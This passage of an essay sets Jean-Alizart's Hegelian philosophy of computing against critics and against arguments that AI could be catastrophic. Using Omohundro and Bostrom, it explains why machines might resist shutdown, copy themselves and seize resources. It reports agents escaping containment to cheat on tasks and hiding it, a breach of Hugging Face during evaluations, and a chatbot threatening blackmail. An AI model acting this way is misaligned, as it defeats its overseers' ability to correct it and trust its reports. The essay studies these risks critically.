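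He might also deny that there is a fixed plan. Hegel wrote that the owl of Minerva flies only at dusk, meaning that philosophy understands an age once it is over, and many Hegelians infer that history has an order only in hindsight. Alizart can't easily say this, because he speaks of a destiny and tells philosophers what to do next. Telling them what to do does suggest that the outcome depends on whether people do it. Marxists had the same trouble explaining why an inevitable revolution needed a party. But if the universe may fail to wake up, or may wake up badly, a happy ending is no longer guaranteed and the fear returns. Alizart can answer Bauer's charge or reassure people who fear computers, but I doubt he can do both with the same argument.

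### Is hostility to AI a prejudice?

In June 2025 Franck Cochoy, a sociologist of markets at the University of Toulouse, argued in the online review AOC for welcoming AI "among humans". According to Bonanni, who replied with an open letter that September, Cochoy thinks it is anthropocentric to deny machines an intelligence of the same kind as ours, and places this "Luddism" alongside racism and sexism. The comparison assumes that there is someone in the machine who can be wronged, which is the point in dispute, while the people wronged by racism undoubtedly exist.

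Bonanni distinguishes four meanings of intelligence: a stock of knowledge, the ability to understand, the ability to act effectively, and the ability to live well with one's surroundings and with others. Cochoy, following the neuroscientist Anil Seth, defines intelligence as the capacity to reach goals in a wide range of environments. Bonanni says this covers only effective action and the data processing behind it. He traces the reduction of reason to calculation from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described reasoning as adding and subtracting, to the self-interested calculator of liberal economics. He thinks people who call machines intelligent lower humans to the level of machines without raising the machines.

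This charge mostly doesn't apply to Alizart, who requires self-consciousness and would find Seth's definition too minimal. Bonanni's stronger objection is that the body itself perceives, and doesn't just collect data and send it to the brain. If so, a Spirit that moved into "pure information" would lose part of its intelligence.

He also attacks the picture of the world as a machine. Following the writer Jacques Luzi, he traces modern technoscience to the belief in a clockmaker God. He quotes David Hume in support of the world-machine, but the speaker is Cleanthes, a character in a dialogue critical of the idea. Alizart has replaced the clock with a computer, so the criticism applies to him, though he can reply that a clock needs an outside maker and Hegel's Spirit does not.

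Bonanni also complains that followers of the sociologist Bruno Latour use the word "hybridity" to mix people, animals, computers and rivers into a single society. He answers that living beings are born and have dignity, while artefacts are made and have a price. Alizart's "synthesis" blurs this distinction. Yet the distinction is easy to apply to the edited child, who was born and is therefore a person, whatever the doctors did to the cells.

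Bonanni's most damaging point for Alizart is about power, and it extends Canguilhem's complaint about hidden decision-makers to a whole industry. Particular companies and public research centres develop AI, he writes, not "humanity", and he thinks they serve capital and the state. The passages that Bauer translates never mention these companies or research centres. Bauer marvels that silicon and coltan now calculate the dimensions of the universe, but much of the world's coltan comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where, Bonanni says, militias are devastating the country as the digital industry takes its minerals. He also cites an International Labour Organization report that jobs held by women are three times as exposed to automation as those held by men. Telling a secretary that she has always been a synthesis does little to address her fear of losing her job to a program.

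Bonanni weakens his case when he calls AI a gadget that ordinary people can easily do without, because they can't delete a chatbot that their employer has bought.

No later statement by Alizart about AI has turned up. The closest is his interview with 421 about *Cryptocommunism*, where he says the left cannot go on treating technology as "alien or evil". He refers to Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who called on progressives to take the idea of the future back from neoliberalism. On money, at least, he asks who controls the system, and he sees part of Bitcoin's appeal in the fact that no single company or state controls it. Large AI models are a harder case for him because few besides big companies and states can afford to train one from scratch.

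## Does this answer the arguments that AI could be catastrophic?

Alizart replies to people who fear that machines are invading human territory. Researchers who warn of catastrophe mostly fear instead that people will build machines that are extremely good at reaching goals without giving them the right ones. The best-known versions of this argument come from Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher. Both wrote before *Informatique céleste* appeared, but neither the passages Bauer quotes from the book nor Labourdette's summary of it mentions them. Comparing them with Alizart therefore tests his ideas against an argument he may never have meant to answer.

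### How a chess robot could be dangerous

The argument now usually runs like this:

1. A machine can be highly intelligent whatever its final goal is.
2. For almost any final goal, it helps to stay in operation, to keep the goal unchanged and to have more resources.
3. Developers cannot reliably choose which goals a machine acquires in training.
4. A capable enough machine with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction and to take what people need, and it might succeed.

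Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his 2008 lecture, argues that even a robot that only plays chess could hurt people. It can't play chess once somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently capable one would try to prevent that. It would also copy itself onto other machines and take resources. He says this holds whether engineers build it out of neural networks or theorem provers, as long as it picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) extends the argument to companies, insect hives and bacteria. The argument doesn't apply to odd goals, such as turning oneself off.

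The first of two claims in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows some exceptions, since a very stupid system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis and uses AIXI as one example. AIXI is a mathematical specification of an ideal planner that works the same way for whatever reward its designer writes in, although no real computer could run it.

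Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists self-preservation, protection of the final goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He points out that an agent can pursue such aims without feelings, just as people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. Even a machine with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had nothing better to do.

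Bostrom also says this might fail when a machine has strong rivals or no easy way to expand, since more resources may then not be worth the effort of getting them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought the case for convergence was compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to model it mathematically.

None of this shows that anyone will build a machine with a bad goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that present methods would produce one. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals into it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the result will have goals that nobody intended. They conclude that building a superhuman AI this way would kill everyone. Omohundro was less pessimistic in 2016, when he wrote that he had seen no evidence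 that designing safe goals was extremely hard.

The International AI Safety Report (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes two ways training can go wrong. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

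The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gives it enough access and permissions to do damage.

### Natural machines can still do harm

All of Alizart's main claims about computers could be true without weakening the argument that AI could be catastrophic, because that argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. The International AI Safety Report notes in a footnote that the relevant capabilities, such as evading oversight, concern only a system's outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about consciousness or experience. Suther's doubt about whether anything matters to a machine doesn't weaken the argument either, since a chess program can beat nearly everyone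 even if losing doesn't matter to it.

It also makes no difference whether the machine is natural. In Labourdette's account, robots and artificial intelligences may belong to nature much more than people suppose, but natural things such as cholera can still be deadly. If anything, continuity between machines and living things makes the argument easier to accept. Omohundro recalls critics who told him that only evolved systems have the drives he describes, and a philosopher who thinks machines work on the principles of life can hardly make that objection.

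Alizart bases his denial that transhumanism exists on the long partnership between people and tools. But the risk argument concerns tools that can plan around their users' attempts to stop them. Earlier tools couldn't do this, and people could simply put them down, so their history is poor evidence about tools that can.

A catastrophe may be worse on Alizart's view than on most others. If the universe thinks only through human beings, killing them all would also end the universe's knowledge of itself. If machines can think on their own, they could carry on Spirit's work after humanity was gone, so his hopeful story could still come true for the universe even if it ended badly for everyone now alive.

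### Would a machine that knew itself be kind?

Alizart expects the growth of self-consciousness to bring reconciliation, including between humans and non-humans. If every mind became reconciled with others as it grew more intelligent, the orthogonality thesis would be false, because no highly intelligent machine would be willing to harm people in order to count sand.

In Hegel's account, a master can't get the recognition he wants from a servant he dominates. A machine that subdued humanity might end up in the same position, but only if it wanted recognition. A machine that wanted nothing but more digits of pi would get them whether or not anyone respected it.

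Omohundro's machines do resemble Hegel's minds in two ways. They study themselves closely, because a careless change to their own software could ruin everything they do afterwards. They also have a reason to remove contradictions. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy. (Bostrom thinks this pressure has limits, since an agent that expects nobody to exploit its muddles may find them cheaper to keep than to fix.)

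The disagreement is about how self-knowledge affects a goal. In Hegel's history, people who understand what they have been pursuing see what was wrong with it and start to want something else. In Omohundro's account, a machine that understands its goal is better able to protect it. Removing contradictions from the machine's preferences makes them consistent, but its goal can still be to make paperclips.

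Bostrom does describe cases in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose. It might do so to win the trust of others, or because it already wanted to become, for instance, a compassionate agent. People do something similar when they decide to have a child whom they expect to love for its own sake. Alizart's hope would hold in general only if every sufficiently intelligent agent had a wish of this kind. Hegel may have thought that every rational being has one, but Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't include it.

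A Hegelian can object that Bostrom's definition is too narrow. Hegel distinguished the Understanding, which sorts and calculates, from Reason, which can also judge whether an end is worth having. *Remembering the Human Microcosm* (2026), an essay that uses Hegel to argue against equating thinking with computing, calls the Understanding mechanical and "loom-like". On the Hegelian view, orthogonality might hold for the Understanding but not for Reason.

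Bostrom already allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them. Even if there are, he writes, a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. He uses Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who doesn't care about any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. Alizart would therefore have to show not only that Reason leads to reconciliation, but also that nothing can become dangerously good at planning without acquiring Reason. Bostrom also includes "spiritual enlightenment" in a list of values that nobody should assume a superintelligence will share.

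Hegel's claim about Spirit also concerns history as a whole, and he never promised that each person in it would be reconciled with the others. In his lectures on the philosophy of history, he called history a slaughter-bench and described a "cunning of reason" that uses the passions of ambitious individuals for ends they don't see. Caesar could advance Spirit while seeking power for himself. A single trained system is in Caesar's position, so Hegel's optimism about history is no assurance about what that system will do to the people around it.

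The best argument for applying the claim to language models is that they learn from an enormous written record of human life, including its moral lessons. Bostrom discusses a similar possibility for digital minds copied from human brains, which might inherit human motives, though he warns that the copying could corrupt them. But the written record of Spirit's history includes quarrels and threats as well as reconciliations, and a machine that learns from it inherits them all. The International AI Safety Report describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you".

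### An illustration: a machine that maximises information

Alizart closes his book with the ideal that people should live so that information grows "in extension and quantity", in Quadern de les Idees's translation. He does not propose this as an objective for a machine, but treating it as one shows how easily a noble goal can go wrong.

Suppose engineers tell a powerful machine to increase the amount of information in the world, measured in Shannon's bits. The machine has an empty one-terabyte drive, which holds a trillion characters at eight bits each. If it fills the drive with random noise, the drive scores 8 × 10¹² because every bit is unpredictable. English prose would score only about 10¹², because it is so predictable that each character adds roughly one bit. (A reader can almost always predict the *u* after a *q*.) The machine therefore chooses noise, which scores about eight times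 higher, and it can raise the total further by writing noise over any library it can reach.

The machine would then have a reason to get more drives and the electricity to run them, and to stop anyone who tried to correct its instructions. If the engineers had counted physical entropy too, it could melt ice instead, which would add far more bits.

Alizart would surely reply that he means information that somebody understands, since his sentence ties the growth of information to the growth of consciousness, and storing random data makes nobody more conscious. This is a fair reply, but the engineers would then need to measure something other than the amount of information.

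They might measure how much a memory's contents reduce uncertainty about the outside world. Noise that isn't about anything would then score zero, but a camera recording every raindrop on a roof would score very well, even if nobody ever looked at the recording.

Economists and computer scientists have a measure that comes closer. Bostrom explains in a note that the value of a piece of information is the difference between how well someone can expect to do when choosing with it and without it. Suppose a driver reaches a fork where one road is blocked. The open road takes one hour, and trying the blocked one first takes three. A driver who has to guess can expect to spend two hours, so the single bit that identifies the open road is worth an hour. The terabyte of noise is worth nothing because it doesn't help the driver choose.

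This measure would disappoint Alizart, however, because it also assigns zero value to information that never affects a decision, including most of what astronomers know about distant galaxies. Bostrom notes that the usual model leaves out the possibility that people value knowledge for its own sake, as Alizart does.

It also depends on whose decisions count and what those people want. A map of a city's water supply is valuable both to the people who maintain it and to someone who plans to poison it. A measure of understanding would therefore have to specify who should understand what, and it would need a test that the machine couldn't pass by cheating. Asking people whether they understand wouldn't be enough, because the systems in the feedback experiment learned to convince people without being right. Settling all this would require the machine's engineers to make most of the moral choices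 that "more information" seemed to spare them.

### Better reasons for doubt

Alizart's philosophy gives little reason to reject the risk argument, but sceptics offer other reasons. Thelot argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that the warnings are so similar to older prophecies of doom that they matter less for policy than as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties". Bauer says much the same about Alizart, whose version of the story has a happy ending. The resemblance may well explain why some people find the warnings gripping. But people don't have to take the risk argument on faith, as they would a prophecy. They can check, for example, whether a chess robot can play chess once it has been unplugged.

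Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, questions Omohundro's expectation that machines would improve themselves almost without limit. Salib argues that an AI would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI, since the successor might not share its goals. This is also a problem for Alizart, because it gives each stage of Spirit a motive to prevent the next one. Salib still thinks AI is dangerous in other ways, and wants regulators to focus more on those dangers.

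Some of the evidence also supports the sceptics. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight worrying properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They assessed whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole property and applied outside the laboratory. They rated the overall evidence for loss of control as only "weakly plausible", and no study scored highly for realism. They chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, so the evidence from a more representative sample might be even weaker.

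They found that the evidence leaned against AI systems having situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. The study with the soundest method found evidence against it, and the two studies in its favour could not rule out that a model had memorised facts about models like itself. The International AI Safety Report treats situational awareness as more likely, because leading models have begun to distinguish tests from real use.

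Uuk and colleagues are not sceptics. Their grade describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and they say the theoretical argument still stands. They covered no systems from after mid-2025. Responsible researchers also cannot make the most alarming tests fully realistic, because that would give a system a real chance to escape.

The International AI Safety Report, which covered evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The following summer, AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described agents from leading companies that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and altered their answers to hide it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed further cases of agents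 that had exceeded their instructions.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, found that the Hugging Face breach combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. This weakens the objection that such behaviour appears only in artificial tests, though cheating on a task is far from a catastrophe. The Panel, which the UN General Assembly established, does not predict a severe loss of control. People stopped the agents this time, but the Panel does not take this as assurance that they could stop more capable ones.
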